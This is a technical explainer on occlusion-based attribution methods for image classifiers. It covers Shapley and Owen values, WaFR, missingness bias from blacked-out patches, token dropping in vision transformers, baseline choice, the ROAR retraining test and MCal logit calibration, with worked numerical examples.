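How well this works with more copies depends on the weights. Suppose any one of ten patches of lawn is enough to raise a score by 5. A patch then matters only when the other nine are hidden. If each patch has an even chance of being visible, the other nine are all hidden in one mask out of 512, so the equal-weight fit gives each patch about 0.01. Only about eight of 8,000 random masks would hide the whole lawn, too few to measure such a small effect. The Shapley value gives each patch 0.5, because each patch comes first in a tenth of the orders and raises the score by 5 only in those.

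Averaging can't show whether regions act together. Here is the car classifier again, next to two others. One requires both wheels to be visible, and the other adds 2.5 for each visible wheel.

| | Either wheel is enough | Needs both wheels | Adds the wheels separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one wheel | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Score with both wheels | 5 | 5 | 5 |
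| Shapley value of each wheel | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pair interaction | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Drop from hiding one wheel | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| R² of the equal-weight fit | 67% | 67% | 100% |

All three classifiers produce the same Shapley map, but hiding the front wheel has no effect on the first classifier's score, removes all of the second's and halves the third's. More masks wouldn't help, since the Shapley values in the table are already exact. Reducing four scores to two numbers loses the information, and later proofs extend this limit to additive maps in general. Reporting R² would show that the first two classifiers involve an interaction, but not whether the wheels are redundant or depend on each other.

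### How SHAP divides an image

Shapley values for individual pixels would need too many masks, so the SHAP software has a Partition Explainer that works from large blocks to small ones. It halves the image along its longer side, then halves each half, and so on. Within each block it calculates a variant of the Shapley value called the Owen value, in which the blocks outside the current one are either entirely visible or entirely hidden. Expanding every block down to depth d takes on the order of 4^d runs of the classifier, so the software keeps splitting only the block with the largest total value until it reaches a fixed number of runs.

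The position of the cuts affects the result when regions interact. Suppose the first cut puts the bird's beak and eye in one block and the wing in the other. Each block then gets half of the three-way effect of 6, so the wing gets 3 and the beak and eye get 1.5 each. The resulting values are 4.5 for the beak, 4.5 for the eye and 5 for the wing. If the first cut groups the beak with the wing instead, the values are 4.5 for the beak, 6 for the eye and 3.5 for the wing. The wing drops from first place to last, although the classifier and all eight scores are the same.

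In *ShapBPT* (2026), Rashid, Amparore and colleagues replaced the straight cuts with ones that follow the content of the image. Their method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest product of squared colour range, area and the square root of the perimeter. It then explores the resulting tree of regions from the top down, using the same Owen formula. They reason that areas of similar colour and coherent shape probably have similar Shapley values, so isolating an object should take fewer splits.

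Seven experiments, with 274 to 621 images each, covered convolutional networks, vision transformers, an object detector and an anomaly detector. The new tree outperformed the straight cuts across models, datasets and measures, and it beat most competing methods with only 100 runs. In a separate study, 20 people each ranked four kinds of map by helpfulness for four images. The new maps came first 51% of the time, Grad-CAM 33%, LIME 10% and the Partition Explainer 6%.

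Some of these results favour maps that follow object outlines, as the new tree's maps do by design. People may prefer such a map, and it will overlap better with a human-drawn outline, even when the classifier relies partly on the background. In contrast, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* tested both methods on ResNet50 and found that the Partition Explainer did better on both deletion (0.066, against 0.125 for ShapBPT) and insertion (0.734, against 0.714). That comparison was also uneven, because the Partition Explainer had 5,000 runs and a blurred baseline, while ShapBPT had 1,000 runs.

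### WaFR: searching very large images

Fixed grids work badly on very large images. With a 7 × 7 grid, one cell of a microscope slide 100,000 pixels wide is over 14,000 pixels across, and a small tumour takes up a tiny part of it. WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine), the method that *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* introduces, deals with this by adding a search:

1. It divides the image into 4 × 4 squares and hides each one in turn.
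2. It splits a square into quarters if hiding it changed the logit by more than 25% of the largest change at that level, then tests the quarters in the same way. It continues down to squares of about 8 pixels (on slides, one 224-pixel patch).
3. It scores 127 random masks on a 16 × 16 grid and fits a linear model to them, with a penalty that favours few or spatially smooth effects. This ranks the areas that the search didn't resolve.

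The baseline is a blocky blur, which replaces each pixel with the average colour of its cell in a 16 × 16 grid. For images no larger than the classifier's normal input, WaFR skips the search and fits the linear model to 1,023 masks.

On artificial scenes containing one target pattern, the number of runs WaFR needed hardly grew with image size, from 168 at 256 pixels a side to between 188 and 222 at 8,192. Its highest-ranked pixel was on the target at least 99.5% of the time. On slides it needed a median of 176 runs, and its AUC for ranking tumour patches was 0.949, compared with 0.778 for Kernel SHAP, 0.744 for LIME and 0.608 for RISE. h-Shap, a hierarchical Shapley method, came closest with 0.922, but on the one slide timed for all methods it took 27,968 runs and WaFR took 458. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, located tumours better than WaFR.

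The paper also reports R² on held-out masks for ordinary ImageNet photographs, which indicates how nearly additive the scores were. With 127 masks, the linear model explained 61% of the variance for ResNet50 and 63% for VGG16. Part of the unexplained variance must be estimation error rather than interaction, because the model had to estimate 256 patch effects from 127 masks.

Changing the baseline from plain grey to the blocky blur raised R² by about 0.07 with 1,023 masks. The paper concludes that responses are closer to additive when the coarse content of the image remains. But the blur also changes the image less, and smaller changes are generally easier to fit with a straight line, so the higher R² doesn't show that the classifier combines regions more simply than the results with grey masks suggest.

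WaFR's final maps are rankings, not contributions in logit units. At normal image sizes, it rescales the linear fit to a maximum of 1 and adds a rescaled second estimate with a weight of 0.15. On large images, it puts the small squares found by the search first and fills in the rest by rank. These steps help to locate a tumour, but the resulting scores can't be meaningfully added.

The search also has the problem of the two wheels, because it hides one square at a time while everything else stays visible. In an example with four copies of a pattern, any one of which was enough for the classifier, WaFR found only one. On artificial scenes with two or four copies, WaFR, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each found between 29% and 70% of the copies.

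## A flatworm classified as a crossword: errors caused by blacked-out patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of a photograph that ResNet-50 had correctly classified as a flatworm. Blacking out random patches changed the label to "crossword puzzle". Blacking out the most prominent or the least prominent patches changed it to "jigsaw puzzle" in one case and "cliff dwelling" in the other. Flatworms don't look like any of these things, but the masked photograph, like a crossword, was a grid with black squares.

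Jain and colleagues named this problem missingness bias. It violates the first condition for reading occlusion scores, which is that the classifier handles masked images sensibly. Covering one patch in 196 may do little harm, but LIME and RISE often hide half of the regions or more. Hiding many regions at once lets them detect two redundant wheels, but also exposes them to more of this bias.

### What happens as more patches go black

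Jain and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They compared ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S, a small vision transformer (22 million). For ResNet-50 they painted patches black, and for ViT-S they deleted patches from the input (token dropping). They removed patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first. Salience is a rough estimate of how strongly a patch affects ResNet-50's output, and they used the same removal orders for both networks.

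ImageNet's test photographs are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so an accurate classifier should use all the labels about equally often. When a random half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50 used a few labels far too often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which is clear evidence of a systematic error. ViT-S still spread its labels almost evenly, though this doesn't show that they were right, since random guessing would also produce an even spread.

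ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly as patches were removed, even when the least salient ones went first. The classification should depend little on those patches, so Jain and colleagues attribute these changes more to the mask than to the lost content. ViT-S usually kept its original label even when large parts of the image were missing.

A changed label can still be sensible, so the study measured how close each new label was to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Once 25% of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, while ViT-S's were still related. For the three masked flatworms, ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

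Jain and colleagues also found the bias in three convolutional networks besides ResNet-50 (ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16) and in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. The results were similar when they filled the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel instead of black. Blurring the patches, which hides less, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Irregular segments produced the bias just as square patches did, but very large patches reduced it.

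In another test, they removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still detected the same other objects. ResNet-50's list of objects changed more than ViT-S's. Some change is reasonable, because a person is a real clue that a tennis racket might be present, but both networks lost that clue, so its loss doesn't by itself explain the difference between them.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. An additional experiment separates the two effects by blacking out patches for ViT-S as well. ViT-S with blacked-out patches showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

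These results come from two networks from 2022 that are small by current standards. Both were trained with only random crops and mirror images, without methods such as CutMix, which pastes rectangles from one training photograph into another. Training on such rectangles may make a network less sensitive to black ones, so the size of the bias needs to be measured again for each new network.

### LIME with eight colours

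If LIME's scores describe the classifier, they should not depend much on the colour used to hide a region. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, which gives black, white and six bright colours. For each image and each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of top-ranked patches. They measured the overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

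For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a score of roughly 0.05. Black masks and white masks could therefore highlight almost entirely different parts of the same photograph when used to explain the same prediction.

Some of this disagreement may come from LIME's random masks rather than the colours. Each run estimated 196 numbers from 1,000 masked images, so two runs with the same colour but different masks would also disagree somewhat. For ViT-S with token dropping, agreement was perfect only because there is no colour to change. This makes the explanation reproducible but doesn't show that it is correct.

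To test correctness, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the predicted label changed. A good explanation should change it sooner than a poor one. For each network they compared four rankings:

- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a second copy of the network, trained from a different random start
- LIME's ranking for the other type of network
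- a random ranking

On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the label at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed the label most often, followed by the ranking from its second copy. The ResNet-50 ranking and the random one changed few labels.

The test of LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 removes patches by painting them black. If black patches change the label wherever they fall, the test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones, so it doesn't show that LIME's explanations are no better than random. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing, the same test did separate the rankings, and the network's own ranking scored best. The deletion test introduced with RISE has the same weakness when the replacement colour disturbs the network.

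### How a transformer can leave a patch out

A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of all of them. If S is the set of tokens present, the update for token i is

the sum, over the tokens j in S, of wᵢⱼ × the content of token j

where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (the sum of exp(sᵢₗ) over the tokens l in S)

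and sᵢⱼ is a learned measure of how relevant token j is to token i. Nothing here requires exactly 196 tokens. To drop a patch, you delete its token after the position has been added and before the first layer. The weights of the remaining tokens still sum to 1, and each token keeps its original position, so the network doesn't treat the patches on either side of a gap as neighbours. A program can get the same effect by leaving the token in place and setting every weight on it to zero, which is called attention masking.

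A convolutional network has no equivalent step. Its filters compute weighted sums over small blocks of adjacent pixels, with a fixed weight for each position. Leaving a pixel out of the sum has the same effect as setting its value to zero, which is also a colour (close to medium grey after the usual rescaling of pixel values). The filter then responds to the edge between the photograph and the grey area as it would to any other edge. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, mention convolutional networks modified to suppress masked areas, but these require changes to the network's design.

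Token dropping can remove only whole tokens. If a segment covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire patch, so slightly more of the image disappears than intended. A token can also cover several patches. According to *SpurLens* (2025), which tests whether multimodal language models rely on misleading cues, Qwen2-VL divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. The smallest area that can be dropped is therefore 28 × 28 pixels.

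### What later work confirms and qualifies

Researchers have since built attribution methods on token dropping. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) discards tokens from medical images until the prediction changes, for example from "polyp" to "no polyp". In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use a form of occlusion that drops each of the 196 tokens in turn, instead of covering patches with a grey square, and records how far the probability of the correct class falls.

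Kang and colleagues also show eight masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped. ResNet-50 labels a panda "soccer ball", a corgi "doormat" and a brambling, a kind of finch, "crossword puzzle". So the flatworm wasn't a unique case, but eight selected images can't show how common such errors are.

A larger test in the same paper compared two methods on 4,375 images in which people had marked the object. One method dropped tokens one at a time, and the other added random noise to the whole object or the whole background. The methods agreed on whether a network relied more on the background than on the object for 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the network and the measure. Kang and colleagues say that noise may introduce its own bias. Redundancy could also explain some of the disagreement, because noise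 covers a whole lawn at once, while dropping one token leaves the rest of the lawn visible.

Token dropping doesn't always remove the bias. Sridhar and colleagues tested attention masking on a vision transformer that classifies chest X-rays. They measured how far masking shifted the frequencies of the predicted classes (0 means no shift). Black patches gave 0.170 and attention masking gave 0.150, a much smaller improvement than the ImageNet results would suggest. Part of such a shift can be legitimate, because hiding the signs of a disease should make "healthy" more likely.

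Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) report the most serious problem in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. They tested eight pretrained vision transformers in 1,000 trials per image, each time keeping only about 10% of the patch tokens, in one or a few square blocks at random positions. When they dropped the rest at the input, seven of the models still gave their original prediction in 17% to 56% of the trials. The eighth, SigLIP 2, did so in 0.9%.

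Unlike the other models, SigLIP 2 has no prefix tokens. These are extra tokens, such as the classification token of a standard vision transformer, that don't correspond to any patch and remain when patches are dropped. Wyatt and colleagues argue that transformers need a few "sink" tokens to hold information about the whole image. SigLIP 2 has to use patch tokens for this, and dropping patches can remove them.

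Two interventions support the explanation. Deleting the prefix tokens of another model, DINOv3, at the input reduced the share of predictions it kept from 43.9% to 0.2%. For SigLIP 2, the researchers dropped tokens halfway through the network, after the sinks had formed, but always kept the five tokens with the largest values. This raised the share from 8.7% to 36.6%, whereas keeping five random tokens raised it only to 11.7%.

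The problem also distorts attribution maps. Wyatt and colleagues scored each token by the average probability of the predicted class when that token was kept, minus the average when it was dropped. They measured how much of the positive score fell outside the box around the object, adjusted so that an even spread over the image gives 1. The other seven models scored 0.31 to 0.36 when the tokens were dropped at the input. SigLIP 2 scored 0.94, and on average its most important patches were in the corners of the image. The missing sinks probably caused this result, so the map shouldn't be taken as evidence that SigLIP 2 ignores the object.

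Keeping only 10% of the tokens is a harsher test than Jain and colleagues used. But SigLIP 2's maps still didn't favour the object when Wyatt and colleagues kept up to about two thirds of the tokens and dropped the rest at an early layer, even though more of its predictions survived. Token dropping is therefore a good way to remove a patch only if the network tolerates it, which needs to be checked for each network. This exception matters in practice because SigLIP models are widely used to process images for multimodal language models.

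### How a mask can imitate an interaction

None of the papers above derives how missingness bias can look like an interaction between regions, but the derivation needs only the definition of the pair interaction.

Suppose that every visible region adds a fixed amount to the score, so that the regions contribute independently. Suppose also that the mask itself changes the score by g(k) when k regions are masked, with g(0) = 0. Take two regions i and j that contribute a and b. Let k of the other regions be masked, and let A be the total contribution of those still visible. The four scores in the pair interaction are then

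- both visible: A + a + b + g(k)
- only i visible: A + a + g(k+1)
- only j visible: A + b + g(k+1)
- neither visible: A + g(k+2)

The interaction is the first score minus the second and third, plus the fourth. A, a and b cancel, which leaves

g(k+2) − 2g(k+1) + g(k)

Suppose the first masked region lowers the score by 3 and the second lowers it by 1 more. If g(k) is the total change in score after masking k regions, then g(0) = 0, g(1) = −3 and g(2) = −4. With all other regions visible, the calculated interaction for every pair is g(2) − 2g(1) + g(0) = −4 + 6 + 0 = 2, even though no regions actually interact.

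Here is the effect, again with invented numbers, on a bird whose beak, eye and wing contribute exactly 4, 4 and 6. Masking the third region does no further damage, so g(3) = −4.

| Visible regions | Sum of contributions | Effect of the mask | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| beak and eye | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| beak and wing | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| eye and wing | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| beak | 4 | −4 | 0 |
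| eye | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| wing | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| none | 0 | −4 | −4 |

With the wing visible, the interaction between beak and eye is 14 − 7 − 7 + 2 = 2. With the wing masked, it is 5 − 0 − 0 − 4 = 1. The difference is a three-way dividend of 1, so someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the network responds to the combination of beak, eye and wing. The occlusion scores are also too high, at 7, 7 and 9 instead of 4, 4 and 6, and a patch of empty sky would get 3.

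The sign of the false interaction depends on how the damage builds up. If the first masked patches do the most damage, as in this example, regions appear to depend on each other. If a few black patches are harmless but many start to look like a crossword, the damage accelerates and the regions appear redundant. If every masked patch does the same amount of damage, the false interaction is zero, but every region's occlusion score is still too high by that amount.

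A good additive fit therefore can't rule out missingness bias. When each blacked-out patch lowers the score by the same amount, a linear model fits all the scores perfectly. Even in the table, where the amount varies, the equal-weight fit from the previous section has an R² of 98%.

If the effect depended only on the number of masked patches, two patches of blank sky would show the same interaction as the beak and the eye, and you could measure it there and subtract it. In a real network, the arrangement probably matters too, because two adjacent black patches form one rectangle while two distant ones form two squares. The sky patches should therefore at least be the same distance apart as the beak and the eye. It also helps to repeat the measurement with another baseline, such as grey, because an interaction that disappears when the patches are no longer black is weak evidence about how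 the network combines the parts of a bird.

### When the wrong baseline multiplies interactions

A baseline can also distort interactions that do exist. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, study a function that multiplies two inputs after subtracting a constant from each:

f = w × (p − 2) × (q − 3), with p = 3 and q = 4

The output is w. The natural baseline is p = 2 and q = 3, because setting either input to its baseline value makes the output zero. The function then has one nonzero dividend, w for the pair, so each input has a Shapley value of w/2.

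If the baseline is p = 1 and q = 1 instead, the output is 2w with both inputs masked, −2w with only p visible, −w with only q visible, and w with both visible.

| | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both masked | 0 | 2w |
| Dividend of p | 0 | −4w |
| Dividend of q | 0 | −3w |
| Dividend of the pair | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of p | w/2 | −w |
| Shapley value of q | w/2 | 0 |

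The pair's dividend is now six times as large, and each input also has a separate effect. Ren and colleagues prove that for a product of this kind, wrong baseline values for m of the inputs can turn one dividend into as many as 2^m (counting the constant for the fully masked input), with the extra ones belonging to smaller groups of inputs. This happens only if the function already contains an interaction, since an additive function stays additive with any fixed baseline. In the crossword effect, by contrast, the masks themselves create a new pattern. Ren and colleagues describe this too, using the example of black patches over a bird's forehead, eyes and beak that together form a black line.

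To test common baselines, they masked random cells of an 8 × 8 grid on 20 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small photographs (CIFAR-10). They added up the absolute values of the dividends in the masked images, subtracted the amount that pure noise produces, and divided by the total for the original images. A low ratio means masking removed most of the original effects and created few new ones.

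| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional average | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On the digits, the zero baseline left more total effect than the original images had. The ratio doesn't separate original effects that remained from new ones the mask created, and 40 images is a small sample. Still, no standard baseline did well on the photographs.

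The learned baseline in the last row comes from a search for values that make the effects of small groups as weak as possible. Ren and colleagues justify this by Occam's razor, arguing that the baseline that gives the simplest description probably comes closest to how the network works. On 100 artificial functions with known baselines, the method found the right value for about 98% of the inputs. The same check isn't possible for photographs, because nobody knows the right baseline for them. The search also favours descriptions with few interactions, so finding few under a learned baseline is partly a result of the search and not independent evidence that the network combines regions simply.

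## Masked brain scans: four ways to repair errors caused by masks

In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor". When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, leaving it visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Masking also shifted predictions on their other scans towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. This is the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found in ordinary photographs.

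Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by how far masking shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes. If q(c) is the share of masked images that get class c, and p(c) is the share of clean images that do, the bias is

the sum, over the classes c, of q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c))

This quantity, called the KL divergence, is 0 when masking causes no shift. If a network labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but three quarters of the masked ones, the bias is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.13. For the brain scans, the bias was 0.118.

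The measure depends only on totals. If masks turned ten tumours into "healthy" and ten healthy scans into "tumor", it would stay at 0.

There are four kinds of repair:

- Replacement changes the masked image, by filling the gap with plausible content.
- Retraining changes the network's weights, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar.
- Architectural repairs change the computation, so that it skips masked areas.
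- Calibration leaves the image and the network alone and corrects the logits.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

The result of inpainting a hidden beak depends on what the generative model happens to draw. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, therefore average over many fills. Their method, short for prediction difference analysis, works like this for one region:

1. A generative model, the imputer, draws several versions of the region that fit the visible part of the image.
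2. The classifier gives a probability for the class with each version in place, and PredDiff averages these probabilities.
3. The region's relevance is log₂(original probability) − log₂(average probability), which measures in bits how much the region adds to what the rest of the image already shows.

Suppose a classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.96, and four fills for the beak give 0.94, 0.90, 0.06 and 0.02. The average is 0.48, half the original, so the beak's relevance is 1 bit. With a single fill, the relevance could have been as low as 0.03 bits or as high as 5.6 bits. Blücher and colleagues call single-fill methods potentially unreliable because the theory behind PredDiff covers only the average.

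That theory also requires the classifier's outputs to be accurate probabilities and the imputer to draw from the true distribution of images. Blücher and colleagues adjust the outputs by dividing all logits by one constant, but no such simple correction exists for the imputer. Covert and colleagues note that an earlier version of the method for images used only the pixels bordering the gap. The method takes a moderate amount of computation, since a map with 196 patches and 20 fills for each requires 3,920 runs of the classifier.

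### Retraining, and the ROAR test

A network that has trained on images with black patches can learn that black means "missing" and not "a black object". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to test attribution maps. They call the test ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
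2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, in separate runs for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy means the map identified more of the useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting and averaged the results.

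Their comparison with random pixels supports retraining. The network was 76.7% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to tell the classes apart was therefore still in the images, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

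The attribution methods did surprisingly badly. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels replaced:

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1% |
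| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4% |

The gradient measures how much the class score responds to a tiny change in a pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, and Guided Backprop changes how gradients pass back through the network. All three did worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradient over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad computes the gradient's variance over the copies. Both did far better. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion, LIME or RISE, so their results don't show whether those methods do better than random.

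Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test was unfair to the three that did worse. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay, and these often belong to the object. For instance, a feature that two bird species share may get a negative score for the correct species because it is stronger evidence for the other. A retrained network can use these pixels to recognise the object, and its high accuracy makes the map look bad.

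Hooker and colleagues' data support this. When they squared the scores before ranking, so that large negative ones also counted as important, the three methods did slightly better than random. For Guided Backprop with 90% of the pixels removed, squaring improved the result by 8.4 percentage points.

Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The method also stops the network from learning new features to make up for the missing pixels. In their small-scale tests, Integrated Gradients now ranked first, as they had expected from theory. They also use this agreement as evidence that the new test works, which is partly circular. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels and found that it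 barely distinguished between the methods.

When Cai and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to Swin, a type of vision transformer, it did poorly even on the new test. They suggest that interactions may be one reason. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0 for each, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0, because their effects cancel all along the path from the baseline to the input. Yet setting either input alone to its baseline changes the output from 0 to 1.

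In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a different problem, which affects the methods that did well. They blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason, because a network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours but not a large region such as a bird's wing. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels one by one left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

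Neither of those masks uses information about the network, so a low ROAR accuracy may only mean that a method marks compact areas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. The large advantage of these two methods may therefore come partly from the shape of their maps.

ROAR is also broader in scope than an occlusion map. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction.

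### Networks that skip masked areas

Vision transformers can skip masked areas by dropping tokens or masking attention, which requires no fill or retraining. Sridhar and colleagues found that attention masking lowered the bias only slightly on breast tissue, as it had on chest X-rays, and raised it from 0.118 to 0.140 on brain scans. It worked much better in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut the bias on one set of medical exam questions from 0.161 to 0.027.

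XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and accepts missing values, gave the worst results. Compared with filling in the column's average, marking values as missing roughly doubled the bias on one medical dataset and nearly tripled it on another. One possible reason is that each tree sends missing values down a default branch, and XGBoost can't learn which branch to use from training data with no missing values.

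### Correcting the output with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues' own repair, MCal, works only on the logits. If z is the list of logits for a masked image, MCal replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights with one row and one column per class, and b adds a fixed amount to each class's logit. For the four classes of brain scan, that makes 20 numbers to learn. The network itself stays frozen.

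To fit W and b, the researchers take pairs of a clean image and a masked copy. They choose W and b to maximise the probability, on the masked copy, of the class that the network predicted for the clean image. They do this by minimising the average of −ln(that probability), the usual cross-entropy loss. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. In one set of runs, 5,000 training steps took at most five seconds.

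The bias depends on how much of the image is masked, so they recommend a separate W and b for each masking rate. For images they used 16 rates, from 0 to 15/16 of the image masked. They tested MCal with a vision transformer on three kinds of medical image, with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of exam questions, and with XGBoost on three tables of patient data. The numbers below are KL divergences, so lower is better.

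| Dataset | No repair | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
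| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet table | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer table | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography table | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the eighth, the brain scans. MCal also kept or improved accuracy at every masking rate, including on clean images. That such a small correction works so well supports Sridhar and colleagues' view that much of the bias is a superficial shift in the outputs.

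The table doesn't compare MCal with the other repairs on fully equal terms. For images, "replacement" means filling masked regions with the dataset's average colour, so the table doesn't test inpainting or PredDiff. MCal also used a separate correction for each masking rate, while one retrained model handled all of them. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining, and longer retraining sometimes beat the version with separate corrections.

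In the temperature scaling column, the bias of 0.781 for MedMCQA is hard to explain. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number, which can't change the top class, so the bias should match the unrepaired model's. It nearly does on seven other datasets.

MCal needs the logits, which some commercial models don't output. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers and could overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a W that only rescales each logit, which would cut the total to 2,000.

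### What happens when the mask covers the tumour

MCal's training target is always the class predicted on the clean scan, even if the mask hides the tumour. This can conceal a real loss of evidence.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 scans, 80 of which show a tumour. A mask then covers the tumour in those 80 scans and the same area in the other 20, leaving nothing in view that distinguishes the two groups. The network gives all 100 masked scans the same logits, with a 0.1 probability of "tumor". MCal must also give them all the same probability, and its loss is lowest when that probability is 0.8. With this correction, hiding the tumour lowers the probability from about 1 to 0.8 instead of to 0.1, so the tumour's occlusion score shrinks from about 0.9 to 0.2.

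An answer of 0.8 is a good guess at what the network predicted on the clean scan, since that prediction was "tumor" in 80 of 100 cases, but it poorly describes how the network responds when the tumour is missing. Covert and colleagues explain that a model trained to reproduce clean predictions from partly hidden inputs approximates the average clean prediction given what is still visible. MCal does the same, but it receives only the masked logits and can apply only a linear correction.

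The KL measure can't detect this problem. When b is free to vary, the best fit makes each class's average probability on the masked training images equal to its frequency on the clean ones. This holds for any logistic regression with a constant term. The KL measure counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities, so this doesn't guarantee a low score, but MCal's training pushes directly towards one.

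Sridhar and colleagues also tested the explanations by running LIME and SHAP on the brain scans. Keeping only the top-ranked patches reduced the classifier's confidence less with MCal than without it, which they count as a better explanation. Masking the top-ranked patches also reduced confidence less, which they count as greater robustness. But in the deletion test introduced with RISE, a larger drop from masking the top-ranked patches indicates a better map. A correction that pulled every masked prediction back towards the prediction for the unmasked scan would reduce both drops, whether or not the maps improved.

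Other examples are suggestive at best. With MCal, LIME gave less weight to patches at the border of brain scans. It also gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), an informative symptom, in an exam question put to GPT-4o-mini. Sridhar and colleagues say that experts still need to check such changes. A more direct test would cover either the tumour or an equally large area of healthy tissue. After a good correction, covering the tumour should still lower the "tumor" score sharply, while covering the healthy tissue should barely change it.

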